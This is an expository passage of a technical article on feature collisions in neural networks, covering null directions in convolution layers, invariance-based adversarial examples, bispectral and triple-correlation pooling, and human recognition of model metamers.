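| DeiT-Tiny | 768 | 192 | 576 |
| ViT-Base | 768 | 768 | 13 |
| ViT-Large | 768 | 1,024 | 0 |

For AlexNet and DeiT-Tiny, the number of null directions equals the minimum, which is the first column minus the second. ResNet-50 has one more than the minimum. VGG-16 and ViT-Large have no null directions in the first layer, but they still have collisions because they reduce a whole photograph to 1,000 scores.

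Training a network to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause misclassification, barely changes these counts. In the paper's supplement, Ozbulak and colleagues found 83 null directions in ResNet-50s trained this way. This is the minimum possible under any training, since 147 − 64 = 83.

A null direction for one patch is not always a null direction for the whole image. The last three networks in the table are vision transformers, which cut the image into separate patches, so a tester can add a null vector to each patch independently. In ResNet-50 the patches overlap, so changing one pixel affects several of them. Suppose a filter computes 2a + b for each pair of neighbouring pixels (a, b), so that its null direction is (1, −2). If the pairs are separate, adding (1, −2, 1, −2) to four pixels doesn't change the filter's output. If they overlap, there is also a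 middle pair, which changes by (−2, 1), and the filter's output there changes by −3. A direction that works for every patch at once may still exist, such as (1, −2, 4, −8) in this example.

For ResNet-50, comparing the number of inputs and outputs does not guarantee such a direction, because the first layer as a whole turns 150,528 numbers into 802,816. Ozbulak and colleagues report that a visibly distorted photograph has exactly the same ResNet-50 output as the original, but the argument about single patches does not establish this.

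In practice, these collisions are also not perfectly exact, because computers store null vectors with rounding errors. Ozbulak and colleagues put the resulting changes in first-layer output at up to about 10⁻⁷ in single precision and 10⁻¹⁵ in double precision. Later layers may enlarge these differences, and rounding the image to whole pixel levels may leave only a near-collision.

Collisions affect measures that use network features to estimate how similar two images look. LPIPS, a popular measure of this kind, gave a difference of zero between the original and colliding images in the 2026 study, however strong the distortion was. PSNR, an older measure that compares pixels directly, detected the change. Ozbulak and colleagues do not determine how often collisions arise among unaltered images.

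### Same image or same object

If two inputs count as equivalent only when they are the same image, every example so far is a collision. These collisions are a problem for reconstructing an image or measuring its similarity to another, but they are expected in a classifier's final scores.

If equivalence means "same object", a mildly distorted photograph of a dog is still equivalent to the original, so giving both the same features is correct. Null-space search with a large enough β can make the dog unrecognisable, and the shared features then count as a collision. The collision is most serious when a different object becomes clearly visible.

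*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defines an invariance-based adversarial example as an altered input that keeps the network's features, scores or decision while its true class, as judged by a human or another oracle, changes. In an ordinary adversarial example, the true class stays the same and the network's decision changes. When the features match exactly, an invariance-based example is a collision under the "same object" equivalence.

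### Keeping the scores and replacing the rest

To produce such examples without a search, the team built a classifier whose layers are all invertible. It turns an image of d numbers into another list of d numbers, from which it can recover the image exactly. The first part of this list, z_s, contains the class scores. The rest, z_n, doesn't affect which class the classifier chooses.

The attack takes z_s from one image and z_n from another, joins them and runs the network backwards:

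x* = F⁻¹(z_s from image A, z_n from image B)

The new image has exactly A's class scores. A single backward pass produces it, where gradient descent would take thousands of steps.

On both MNIST and ImageNet, the new images looked like B. Photographs of different objects could therefore have identical scores for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network's ImageNet error of 29.5 per cent fell between those of two standard classifiers of the time, ResNet-18 (30.4) and ResNet-50 (24.7). The team also attacked a conventional ResNet, using 3,000 steps of gradient descent to match the scores of a chosen image. They found the same failure, although the scores matched only approximately.

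All these collisions occur in the final scores. The complete list (z_s, z_n) has none, because the network can recover the image from it. z_n still contains the information that distinguishes the objects, but the classifier does not use it.

For MNIST, the team measured this information by training a separate classifier on z_n alone. Its test error was 0.34 per cent, slightly lower than the 0.39 per cent of the original scores. They blame the usual training objective, cross-entropy, which does not require the scores to use all the evidence once some of it is enough to predict the training labels.

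High accuracy can hide this. Suppose the task is to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 10, in many dimensions. A classifier that computes the radius from every coordinate except the last can classify the test points perfectly, because one coordinate rarely matters. But changing only that coordinate can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without affecting the decision.

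The team's remedy trains a second classifier to read the label from z_n while the network learns to prevent this. On MNIST, the scores had an error of 0.38 per cent after this training, and the second classifier's error rose to 27.7 per cent. Swapping z_n then changed a digit's style but not which digit it was. The separation was still incomplete, because the second classifier could identify the digit about 72 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. The team's proof that the remedy works assumes that z_n contains no information about the label.

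They also tested a dataset with an easy shortcut. In one version of MNIST, the position of a single added pixel revealed the digit in the training images, but the test images had no such pixel. A conventional ResNet made no errors on the training images but misclassified 73.8 per cent of the test images, although the digits were as clear as before. The invertible network misclassified 57.1 per cent of the test images with ordinary training and 34.7 per cent with the remedy.

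Defending a classifier against small changes can make this kind of failure more common. A follow-up paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019), reports that classifiers trained to keep the same decision within a fixed distance of each image were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended ones. Some images within that distance belong to a different class, so the decision should change for them.

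## A learned rotation invariant compared with two image classifiers

In *Bispectral Neural Networks*, Sanborn and colleagues ran a feature-collision attack on their rotation-invariant network and on two classifiers that also ignore rotation. The attack found collisions in both classifiers and none in the bispectral network, although the classifiers were slightly better at recognising rotated digits. The results are not fully comparable, because the attack targeted the bispectral network's output before it reached a classifier, but the final outputs of the other two networks.

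### Triple products with learned weights

The network has two stages. The first multiplies the image x, written as a list of n pixel values, by a complex matrix W with n rows and n columns. Each row Wᵢ turns the image into one complex number, Wᵢx. The second stage has no weights of its own and multiplies these numbers in threes:

β(i,j) = (Wᵢx) · (Wⱼx) · (W̄ᵢ ⊙ W̄ⱼ)x

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two rows entry by entry, and the bars mark complex conjugates as before. If the rows of W are the waves of the Fourier transform, β is the bispectrum up to a constant factor.

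The bispectrum combines the coefficients at frequencies j, k and j+k, but when a network starts from random weights, we can't tell in advance which row will end up with which frequency. The third factor therefore uses the product of the rows for j and k, multiplied entry by entry, which is the row for j+k. On three positions, for example, the row for frequency 1 is (1, w, w²), where w = e^(−2πi/3). Multiplying it by itself gives (1, w², w⁴), and since w³ = 1, this is (1, w², w), the row for frequency 2.

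This works for commutative groups, in which the order of two transformations does not matter. Rotations of a flat picture about its centre commute, but rotations in three dimensions generally do not. *bispectrum* (2026), a later paper on making these invariants practical, notes that the learned version does not cover non-commutative groups.

For images of 16 by 16 pixels, W has 256 rows. Because β(i,j) equals β(j,i), the network computes each pair only once, which gives 32,896 complex numbers. It then divides them all by the length of the whole vector:

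φ(x) = β(x) / ‖β(x)‖

This division removes overall brightness from the features. An image and its negative still have different features, because reversing the sign of every pixel reverses the sign of every product.

### The orbit separation loss

To train the network, the team needs to know which images are rotations of each other, but not the angles between them. The loss for a training image x is

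L(x) = Σ ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² + γ · ‖x − W†Wx‖²

The sum runs over the training images y in the same orbit as x, and γ sets the weight of the second term. W† is the conjugate transpose of W.

The first term is small when equivalent images have similar features. A network could make it small by giving every image the same features, so the second term measures how well W† recovers the image from Wx. After each update, the team rescales every row of W to length 1, which pushes W towards matrices that W† inverts exactly.

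We can see why both terms are necessary by trying three choices of W on the signal (0,1,2), with cyclic shifts as the equivalence:

| Choice of W | Squared distance between φ(0,1,2) and φ(2,0,1) | Squared error in recovering (0,1,2) |
|---|---|---|
| Three identical rows, with every entry 1/√3 | 0 | 14 |
| The identity matrix, which copies the signal | 1.75 | 0 |
| The Fourier transform, with rows of length 1 | 0 | 0 |

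The first choice is invariant but keeps only the sum of the signal. With the identity matrix, the only non-zero triple products are the cubes of the signal's entries, which change places when the signal shifts, so the output is not invariant. The Fourier transform satisfies both terms.

Despite its name, the orbit separation loss never compares images from different orbits. The second term prevents W from losing information, but the triple products can still lose it. For example, the signals (10,5,0,5) and (8,9,2,1) from the first section have the same bispectrum without being shifts of each other. The loss is zero for both when W is the Fourier transform on four positions, so a perfect training score does not rule out this collision.

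### How close the trained network comes to a known solution

The team trained one network on shifts and another on rotations. Both used 100 patches of natural photographs, each 16 by 16 pixels. For the rotation network, they rotated each patch by 108 angles drawn at random from the 360 whole-degree angles. They normalized the patches to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

On shifted images, the rows of W converged to the waves of the two-dimensional Fourier transform. Kakarala's theorem applies to the bispectrum built from those waves, so the case for completeness does not depend on a search for collisions. It is still unclear how much the small differences between the learned weights and the exact waves matter.

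A further experiment supports this for small groups. The team trained networks on random signals over each of the three commutative groups with eight elements, without specifying the group to the networks. They then multiplied pairs of learned rows and noted which row each product most resembled. In all three cases, the resulting multiplication table matched that of the group that had generated the data. Because the method picks the nearest row, it can succeed even if the learned waves are slightly wrong.

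On rotated images, the learned rows looked like disk harmonics, the equivalent of Fourier waves for a disk. Kakarala's theorem does not cover this case, as the first section explained. There was no established complete model for rotation, although the paper's introduction claims that the trained network "inherits the completeness of the analytical model". The feature-collision attack is therefore the main evidence that the rotation network is complete.

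### The two classifiers

E2CNN belongs to a family of networks that Weiler and Cesa designed to handle rotations and reflections (*General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs*, 2019). A common version uses the oriented filters described in the second section and keeps the largest response across orientations only after the last convolutional layer. It then combines the responses from different positions, and an ordinary classifier predicts the digit from the results. The invariance is exact only for rotations that map the pixel grid onto itself, such as quarter turns.

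Augerino takes an existing network f and averages its outputs over transformed copies of the image. Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, write this as

f̄(x) = average of f(g·x) over transformations g

Training adjusts both the weights of f and the range of transformations in the average. A small penalty on narrow ranges pushes the range wider, while the classification loss pushes it narrower if it is wide enough to cause mistakes. If the range grows to cover all rotations evenly, the average is exactly invariant to rotation.

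Averaging does not by itself make a representation incomplete. Suppose f multiplies the square of a signal's first entry by its second entry. The average over the three shifts is 2/3 for (0,1,2) and 4/3 for (0,2,1), which are the triple-correlation entries from the first section divided by three. If f instead returned the first entry, the average would be 1 for both signals. The information Augerino discards therefore depends on f, and training on digit labels rewards only telling digits apart.

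### The attack and its results

The targets were images from rotated MNIST, a set of randomly rotated handwritten digits. Sanborn and colleagues reduced the images to 16 by 16 pixels to fit the size of their network. For each target, they drew the starting pixels independently from a standard normal distribution.

They then minimised the squared distance between the features of the two images, using Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each pixel. They started with a learning rate of 0.1 for all three networks and reduced it whenever the loss stopped improving for 10 rounds.

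A result counted as a metamer if its features matched the target's within a tolerance ε, the network assigned it to the target's class, and it lay outside the target's orbit.

The team reports that every random start for the bispectral network ended in the orbit of its target. For E2CNN and Augerino, many of the resulting images were noisy or unrelated to their targets, yet had matching features and the same classification. Some of Augerino's images had structure that resembled parts of the target, and the team roughly estimated that 35 per cent were perceptually similar to it. Augerino's representation is still incomplete, since an image that only resembles the target is not a rotation of it.

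| | Bispectral network | E2CNN | Augerino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | Rotated natural patches | Rotated digits | Rotated digits |
| Labels used in training | Which patches share an orbit | Digit classes | Digit classes |
| Features attacked | Output before the classifier | Layer before the softmax | Layer before the softmax |
| Result of the attack | Rotations of the target | Many unrelated images | Many unrelated images, about 35% similar to the target |
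| Accuracy on rotated MNIST | 98.1% (with a classifier added) | 99.3% | 98.9% |

Each search on the bispectral network matched the target's features and arrived at a rotation of the target. This result is more informative than a failure to match the features. If large families of unrelated images shared the target's features, searches from random starts should often have found them. Rare collisions could still exist that these searches missed.

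The network had also trained only on natural patches, so its success on digits suggests that it learned something general about rotation instead of memorising the orbits of 100 patches.

The most accurate networks were not the most complete, but small differences in accuracy may not mean much. The 98.9 per cent for Augerino matches the figure in Benton and colleagues' own paper. Weiler and Cesa used a version of rotated MNIST with 12,000 training images and 50,000 test images, whereas Sanborn and colleagues made their own from the standard 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

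More recent work suggests that using a bispectrum need not reduce accuracy much. *bispectrum* reports that a version for three-dimensional rotations, followed by a small classifier, came within 0.3 percentage points of the accuracy of comparable networks with learned rotation-aware layers on digits projected onto a sphere. It also ran 4 to 364 times faster.

### Features for rotation against features for digits

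The softmax turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, one for each score, so the layer directly before it should have ten outputs, one for each digit. Sanborn and colleagues do not state the width of the layer they attacked, but ten outputs is the natural reading of their description.

By the counting argument for ordinary classifiers, a continuous map needs at least 255 features to be complete for rotations of a 256-pixel image. E2CNN and Augerino have only ten at this layer, so they were certain to have collisions there, whatever they had learned. The images that share all ten scores with a target typically form a family of at least 246 dimensions, while the target's rotations form a one-dimensional family.

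The team may instead have attacked the hidden layer that feeds the ten scores. Collisions would then be certain if that layer had fewer than 255 units. A wider layer could be complete, but training on digit labels would not specifically favor completeness.

The bispectral network's 32,896 complex numbers are equivalent to 65,792 real ones, so the counting argument does not rule out a complete representation. Many of these numbers are redundant, and having enough of them does not prove that the representation is complete. But unlike a layer of ten scores, the bispectral network could have passed the test.

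The attack therefore adds to the counting argument mainly by showing what the classifiers' collisions look like. We cannot know from counting alone whether two images with the same ten scores are nearly identical sevens or a seven and a patch of noise. The search found collisions involving noisy and unrelated images, which are a more serious failure than collisions between nearly identical ones.

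The two classifiers also had a different task. A digit classifier can correctly give two people's sevens identical scores, but that match would be a collision under the rotation rule. Noise that scores as a seven is an error for either purpose. Augerino's 35 per cent is harder to interpret, because some of those images might be acceptable versions of the same digit without being rotations of the target.

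Sanborn and colleagues judged all three networks by rotation alone, but Augerino can also learn to ignore small shifts, changes of size and shears. If a trained model had learned to ignore small shifts, a slightly shifted copy of the target would count as a collision even though the model had learned to treat the two images as equivalent.

### The bispectral classifier has collisions too

To classify digits, the team first reduced the bispectral features to 500 complex dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the features vary most across a dataset. They then split each complex number into its real and imaginary parts, giving 1,000 real numbers, and passed these through hidden layers of 128, 128, 64 and 32 units to produce a score for each of the ten digits.

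The attack compared features before this reduction, so it did not test whether the reduction merges non-equivalent images. Two images whose features differ only in the discarded directions would have identical features after the reduction. Counting cannot determine whether such pairs exist, because 1,000 is more than 255.

The first hidden layer has only 128 units, so it must give some non-equivalent images the same features. This would be true even if only the roughly 200 pixels inside the central circle could vary. Every later layer inherits those collisions, including the ten scores that produced the 98.1 per cent accuracy.

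The paper's comparison table nevertheless marks the combined system, "Bispectral Network + MLP", as approximately complete (the MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the added classifier). The attack supports that description only for the bispectral network's own output. The abstract's claim of "strong invariance-based adversarial robustness" needs the same restriction, because an attacker does not have to match the bispectral features to reproduce the final digit scores.

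Attacking the ten scores of all three systems would be a fairer comparison. All three would have collisions. The bispectral system's might look more like the target than the others' do, or might be just as noisy. Sanborn and colleagues do not report this test.

A tester could also attack the other two networks at an earlier layer, although this is not straightforward. For E2CNN, the layer would have to come after the pooling over orientations and before the final classifier. For Augerino, the tester would have to average that layer's features over the transformed copies, since the standard design averages only the outputs.

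### Brightness, tolerance and missing counts

The bispectral features ignore brightness, so the search does not steer the image towards the target's brightness. With small steps of plain gradient descent, the image roughly keeps its starting vector length, which is about 16 for 256 random pixels of this kind. Adam can change the length because it scales each pixel's step separately, but it does not steer the length towards the target's.

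Most successful runs should therefore end at a brighter or dimmer copy of a rotated target, so the team's orbit condition makes sense only if the orbit includes changes in brightness.

The paper does not give a value for the tolerance ε, and normalisation makes this omission important. On three positions, for example, the normalised bispectrum features of (0,1,2) and (0,2,1) differ by 0.46. If we add 10 to every entry, the features of the resulting signals, (10,11,12) and (10,12,11), differ by only 0.0004. The two signals are as far apart as before, but their sum now dominates the feature vector, and the components that distinguish their order make up a tiny part of it. A tolerance of 0.001 would count the second pair as a near-collision but not the first.

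A single tolerance would also be stricter for some networks than for others, because two bispectral feature vectors can be at most 2 apart, while a digit classifier's scores have no fixed scale. The baseline suggested earlier, the distance between a target's features and those of its rotated copies, would have made the three networks easier to compare.

Augerino uses a random sample of transformations each time it classifies an image, so the same image's features vary between evaluations unless the tester fixes the sample. A match is meaningful only if the tolerance accounts for this variation, and a match found with one fixed sample should also hold for a new one.

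The main evidence is a figure that shows targets beside the images the search produced. The paper does not report how many targets the team attacked, what share of the runs met each condition, or how close the features were at the end. It gives no numerical rule for deciding whether an image lies in the target's orbit, and it does not state who judged the images for the 35 per cent estimate or how.

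Someone who wanted to supply these numbers could start from Sanborn and colleagues' code repository, which lists trained versions of the rotation and translation networks. It does not list trained versions of E2CNN or Augerino, so repeating the comparison would probably require retraining them.

Sanborn and colleagues describe the rotation network as "approximately complete" and its learned map as "close to complete", but they don't define either phrase numerically. The experiment supports a modest version of this claim, because for the digits they tested, searches from random noise led to rotations of the target and not to unrelated images. The network also differed from E2CNN and Augerino in its training data, training objective and the layer attacked, so the experiment does not show that the triple products caused the difference in results. To isolate the effect of the invariant, a tester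 has to change only the layer that removes rotation, as Sanborn and Miolane did in a later experiment.

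## Replacing max pooling with a complete invariant

In a more controlled comparison, Sanborn and Miolane (2023) trained pairs of networks that differ mainly in the layer that removes rotation. One network in each pair uses max pooling, which keeps each filter's largest response over all rotations, and the other computes the triple correlation of those responses. They report that a feature-collision attack found collisions for every target in the max-pooling network and none in the triple-correlation network. This is good evidence that the choice of layer matters. The triple-correlation network is still not complete, because the convolution before that layer has already discarded part of the image.

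### Group convolution and two ways to pool

The oriented filters described in the second section are an example of group convolution, which applies every transformation in a group to each filter. For rotations, the layer turns filter φₖ to each angle g, multiplies it by the image f pixel by pixel, and adds up the products:

Θₖ(g) = Σᵤ φₖ(g⁻¹u) · f(u)

Here u runs over the pixels. Sanborn and Miolane made the filters as large as the image and, unlike in ordinary convolution, did not slide them across it. Each filter is applied at eight rotations, 45 degrees apart, and the eight resulting numbers form its response. Rotating the image shifts these numbers cyclically, apart from pixel-grid errors, so the response is a signal on a ring of eight positions, and the tools from the first section apply to it.

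Max pooling over the group keeps one number from each response:

μₖ = max over g of Θₖ(g)

The triple-correlation layer instead computes T(a,b) for each response and every pair of shifts a and b. Suppose a filter's response is (5,1,0,0,0,0,0,0) to one image and (5,0,0,0,1,0,0,0) to another. The filter matches both images strongly at one angle, but its weak second match is at the next angle in the first image and at the opposite angle in the second. Max pooling returns 5 for both responses, while T(0,1) is 25 for the first and 0 for the second.

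After pooling, each network has a classifier with three hidden layers and ten outputs. The triple-correlation layer outputs more numbers than max pooling, so its classifier needs more weights. To compensate, the team widened the first hidden layer of the max-pooling network from 64 units to 275. The two networks for rotated digits then had 35,218 and 32,915 parameters. Another difference is that only the max-pooling network applies a ReLU before pooling.

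### Attack results and accuracy

The team chose 100 MNIST digits at random as targets and optimised 100 random inputs, apparently one per target, to reproduce the targets' features just before the classifier. Every run on the triple-correlation network reportedly ended in the target's orbit. On the max-pooling network, the search found, for every target, an input with the same features but no meaningful resemblance to the target.

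Max pooling was certain to produce collisions. The network has 24 filters, so max pooling outputs only 24 numbers, while a complete map for eight rotations of a 256-pixel image needs at least 256. The triple-correlation layer outputs at least that many, so its result was less predictable.

The paper does not state the optimiser, the distribution of the starting pixels, the tolerance for a match or the rule for deciding that an image lies in the orbit. The tolerance matters because the triple correlation multiplies three responses. If we ignore rescaling before pooling, halving an image's contrast divides every feature by eight, so a fixed absolute tolerance is much looser for low-contrast images.

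The triple-correlation networks were also more accurate. On rotated digits, average accuracy over four training runs rose from 95.23 to 96.53 per cent, and on digits that were both rotated and reflected, from 92.17 to 93.06 per cent. On ModelNet10, a collection of three-dimensional objects in ten categories, accuracy rose by 1.84 percentage points for the 24 rotations of a cube and by 3.49 points when reflections were included.

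These gains are weak evidence about completeness, because a layer that passed on more numbers without being complete might also have raised accuracy. The classifier after max pooling receives only 24 numbers, and widening its hidden layer cannot restore information that the pooling removed.

### Each filter can have its own rotation

When two images have matching triple correlations, Kakarala's theorem generally guarantees only that, for each filter, one image's response is a shifted copy of the other's. The shift can differ between filters, whereas rotating an image shifts all the responses by the same amount.

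For example, suppose an image consists of an inner ring and an outer ring of three pixels each, and the rotations are turns of 120 degrees. One filter picks out a single inner pixel, so its response is the inner ring. Another picks out a single outer pixel, so its response is the outer ring.

| | Inner ring | Outer ring |
|---|---|---|
| Image A | (0,1,2) | (0,1,2) |
| Image B | (0,1,2) | (2,0,1) |

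Image B is image A with only the outer ring turned. No rotation of the whole image turns A into B, so the two are not equivalent. But each ring in B is a shift of the same ring in A, so the triple correlations agree for both filters and the images collide. The convolution loses no information, since the two responses contain all six pixels, so the collision arises because the layer pools each filter separately.

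Multiplying responses from different filters can separate these images. The products of the inner and outer pixels at each angle add up to 5 for image A and 2 for image B, and this sum does not change when the whole image rotates. Sanborn and Miolane note that their layer treats filters separately and could in principle be combined with methods for finding correlations between them. Adding a filter that covers both rings can also separate the images. A filter that adds one inner pixel to the outer pixel at the same angle has the response (0,2,4) for A and (2,1,3) for B, which are not shifts of each other.

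Pooling each filter separately can therefore be enough if there are many overlapping filters. The convolution must also keep all the information in the image, and the published networks do not have enough filters for that.

### The null space of the convolution

The following count is an inference from the sizes in Sanborn and Miolane's appendix, not a finding of their paper. Their images have 16 by 16 pixels, and the network for eight rotations has 24 filters. Its convolution turns 256 pixel values into 24 × 8 = 192 responses, so it has at least 64 null directions. An image has only eight rotated versions here, so almost every image along a null direction is a collision under either pooling rule.

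The network is therefore incomplete for images, even though its pooling layer is generically complete for each response. Restricting the images to a central circle does not make the network complete, because the circle still contains the centres of 208 pixels. With eight rotations, the convolution would need at least 32 filters to keep all 256 pixel values.

The network that also handles reflections uses a group the paper calls D16. The published parameter totals fit a group of 16 elements, eight rotations and eight reflections, which gives 24 × 16 = 384 responses. This is more than the number of pixels, so the number of responses does not rule out completeness.

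Subtracting the classifier's weights from the published totals leaves 2,760 parameters for the convolution and its rescaling step in all four digit networks, or 115 per filter. Assuming the usual linear construction, each 256-pixel filter must therefore be a blend of at most 115 fixed patterns. If rotating or reflecting these patterns only gives other blends of them, as one would expect in a software library built for such groups, every response depends on at most 115 measurements of the image. The convolution therefore probably has at least 141 null directions, with or without reflections.

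### Reconciling the count with the published images

Sanborn and Miolane describe the optimised images as "identical to the targets, up to the group action". This is surprising because plain gradient descent leaves the null-space part of the starting image unchanged, so a run that starts from noise should end at a rotated digit plus some of the noise. With 64 null directions, about a quarter of the noise's squared length would remain on average, and with 141, more than half would.

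A very faint starting image could explain the difference. It would leave little noise behind, and the run would end at a rotated target without the part the filters do not measure. If the filters measure smooth patterns, the missing part could be fine detail, which is hard to see in a small picture. Limits on the pixel values could also help explain it, because most of a digit's background is black and cannot become darker. An optimiser such as Adam can change the null part, but does not steer it towards the target's. The paper does not report these settings, so we cannot tell which explanation is right.

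The count may also help explain why the searches did not end with each filter at a different rotation. If the 24 responses could shift independently, there would be 8²³ ways to combine them, about 6 × 10²⁰, even after treating rotations of the whole image as equivalent. But if the responses depend on only 115 measurements, most of these combinations do not correspond to any image. A larger null space therefore makes collisions from independent shifts rarer, while creating more collisions between images that differ only by a component in the null space.

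The most cautious reading is that the searches recovered only what the filters measure in each digit, up to one rotation. That is still far more than max pooling preserved. Both networks use the same kind of convolution, so the difference between their results is some evidence about the effect of pooling.

### The cost of the triple correlation

The triple correlation turns a response of |G| values, where |G| is the number of transformations in the group, into

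|G|(|G|+1)/2

values, because swapping the two shifts makes no difference. For eight rotations this is 36. Rotations in the plane commute, which creates further duplicates and leaves 15 distinct values per filter, the number that fits the published parameter total. With 64 rotations, the formula gives 2,080 values per filter, or 715 without the duplicates.

*The Selective G-Bispectrum and its Inversion*, by a team that includes Sanborn and Miolane, reduces this computation by keeping only the bispectrum entries needed to recover the signal. For 64 rotations, it keeps 64 complex numbers. Computing the triple correlation directly takes on the order of |G|³ operations, while the selective bispectrum takes about |G| log |G| if a fast Fourier transform is available for the group, and |G|² otherwise.

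For eight rotations, the selective version saves almost no space. Its eight entries contain up to 14 real numbers, compared with 15 distinct values for the triple correlation. The saving becomes important for larger groups.

The paper proves completeness for all finite commutative groups, for the rotations and reflections of any regular polygon, and for the symmetries of a cube. When the transformations do not commute, the bispectrum's entries are matrices. The rotations of a cube need 4 of these matrices instead of 25, and the rotations and reflections together need 6 instead of 100. Sanborn and Miolane tried a similar reduction in 2023, but their procedure failed for the cube with reflections. The paper's procedure starts from a different Fourier coefficient and can combine any pair of coefficients it has already recovered.

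These proofs need the same condition on the Fourier coefficients as Kakarala's theorem. For polygons with reflections, they show only that the entries determine the signal up to a transformation. One step in recovering the signal requires a matrix that is known to exist but, according to the paper, is not easy to compute.

### Completeness and accuracy in the selective version

The team compared four pooling layers on digits and handwritten letters, with roughly equal parameter counts within each row. The figures are validation accuracies averaged over ten runs.

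| Data | Filters | Average | Maximum | Selective bispectrum | Triple correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 24 | 74% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Rotated and reflected digits | 4 | 60% | 78% | 93% | 96% |
| Rotated letters | 24 | 40% | 76% | 77% | 80% |
| Rotated and reflected letters | 20 | 38% | 71% | 74% | 79% |

The maximum does well when there are many filters. With only two filters, its accuracy on digits fell below 60 per cent, while the selective bispectrum and the triple correlation stayed above 85 per cent. The paper explains that each additional filter multiplies the number of classes that the maxima could in principle separate. Twenty-four maxima can be enough to identify a digit, though far too few to determine an image. On rotated digits, the maximum scored slightly higher than the selective bispectrum despite being incomplete.

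The selective bispectrum was less accurate than the triple correlation in every row, although the proofs cover both. The team suggests that the triple correlation's redundancy makes it easier for a small classifier to tell inputs apart.

Redundancy in the bispectrum can help separate symmetrical inputs. On four positions, the selective bispectrum keeps B(0,0), B(0,1), B(1,1) and B(1,2). All of these except B(0,0) contain F(1) as a factor. If a signal repeats after two positions, F(1) is zero, so the selective bispectrum retains only the signal's sum. The signals (1,3,1,3) and (2,2,2,2) both give 512, 0, 0 and 0, so they collide, even though their maxima differ. The full bispectrum separates them because it also contains B(0,2), which is 128 for the first signal and 0 for the second.

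With eight rotations, the same thing happens to any image that looks the same after a half-turn. Its responses repeat after four places, so F(1) is zero for every filter. The proofs exclude such images, which have measure zero, but a handwritten 0, 1 or 8 can come close to being one. For these digits, all but one of the selective entries may be very small, which would make near-collisions possible. The paper does not test whether this contributes to the gap in accuracy.

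The paper tests completeness, but on signals instead of images. For each of three signals on a ring of 30 positions, it uses gradient descent to find a signal with a matching selective bispectrum, stopping when the loss falls below 10⁻⁴. Each search ended at a shifted copy of the original signal. The full bispectra also matched, although the search used only the selected entries.

The paper calls this "strictly equivalent" to the earlier attack on images, because rotating an image shifts its response. Equivalence also requires that a shifted response can come only from a rotated image. That condition fails when the convolution has a null space or when different filters can shift by different amounts. A search that starts from a single response cannot find either kind of collision, so the experiment supports the completeness of the layer but does not test a whole network that contains it.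 *Selective Disk Bispectrum*, the 2025 descriptor from the first section, is presented as complete for images themselves, so a tester could check that claim by searching over pixels.

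## When people decide which inputs are equivalent

For photographs and speech, a tester has to ask people which inputs are equivalent, because no group of transformations turns one photograph of a dog into every other, or one recording of a word into every other way of saying it. The tester could count two inputs as equivalent if people cannot tell them apart, or if people put both in the same class, such as "dog".

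The first rule is awkward because it is not transitive. A may look exactly like B, and B exactly like C, while A and C are just distinguishable. Class labels avoid this problem.

Feather and colleagues had another reason for using class labels in their 2023 study, which is that a person comparing two pictures can use any visible detail, including details that do not matter for naming the object. A network trained only to name objects may be right to discard those details. It would then fail the stricter test of whether people can tell the pictures apart, even if it kept everything people use for naming. The class test still exposes serious failures, because anyone who cannot name the object in a matched image can also tell that image from the target.

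### Making the matches and judging them

For each target and each chosen layer, the team minimised the distance between the two inputs' features, divided by the length of the target's feature vector. Images started as faint noise around mid-grey, and sounds as almost silent noise. Each search took 24,000 steps. At first, a step could change the input by a length of at most 1, and this limit halved every 3,000 steps.

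A match had to pass the comparison with random pairs described in the second section, and the network had to assign it to the target's class. If a network had no classifier, the team trained a linear one on its features. Very few inputs passed the comparison but failed the class check.

| | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories | 400 two-second clips, each with a different word in the middle |
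| Task | Choose one of 16 categories | Choose one of 793 words |
| Correct by guessing | 6.25% | 0.13% |
| Correct on unaltered inputs in an earlier laboratory test | 89% | 86% |
| People included | 270, over 12 experiments | 120, over 6 experiments |

Viewers saw each image for 0.3 seconds, then a noise pattern for 0.3 seconds, before clicking on one of 16 icons. Listeners typed the word they had heard. Nobody judged two versions of the same target, so no one could use the original to identify its match. The tests ran online, where people did about as well on unaltered inputs as in the laboratory. The team excluded anyone who got more than one of 16 very easy trials wrong.

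### Recognition falls with depth

The group had found the main effect four years earlier, in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (Feather, Durango and colleagues, 2019). People could recognise matches made at early layers of image and speech networks but not those made at deep layers.

The 2023 study began with ten image networks. Five were standard classifiers, including AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, and the other five had been trained on larger datasets. For all ten, people recognised fewer of the matches from deeper layers, and their accuracy at the last layers was close to the guessing rate of 6.25 per cent. The networks classified the matches about as accurately as the original photographs. The pattern was the same for two speech networks, and matches from their late layers sounded like noise.

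Matches for early layers were easy to recognise mostly because they looked or sounded like their targets. Those layers had discarded little information, so the search could produce little else.

At the late layers, people's errors had no consistent pattern. If the matched images had looked like some other object, viewers would have tended to give the same wrong answer. These failures therefore differ from those Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues produced with their invertible classifier, which gave an image of one clearly visible object the same scores as an image of a different object.

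Feather and colleagues then tested several possible causes:

- **Poor matching.** The small differences in match quality did not predict which inputs people could recognise.
- **Training on labels.** Four self-supervised networks, which learn without labels by giving similar features to different crops of the same picture, also had unrecognisable late matches.
- **Reliance on texture.** Image classifiers tend to use texture where people use shape. Two networks trained on pictures with altered textures had matches that were just as hard to recognise as those of ordinary networks.

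The self-supervised networks were trained specifically to ignore certain changes to their inputs. They learned those invariances, but they also learned others that people do not have.

These results all describe networks from before 2024. The 2025 studies discussed below add some newer designs, such as ConvNeXt, but they too test image networks that are modest-sized by 2026 standards.

### Patterns that disappear in downsampling

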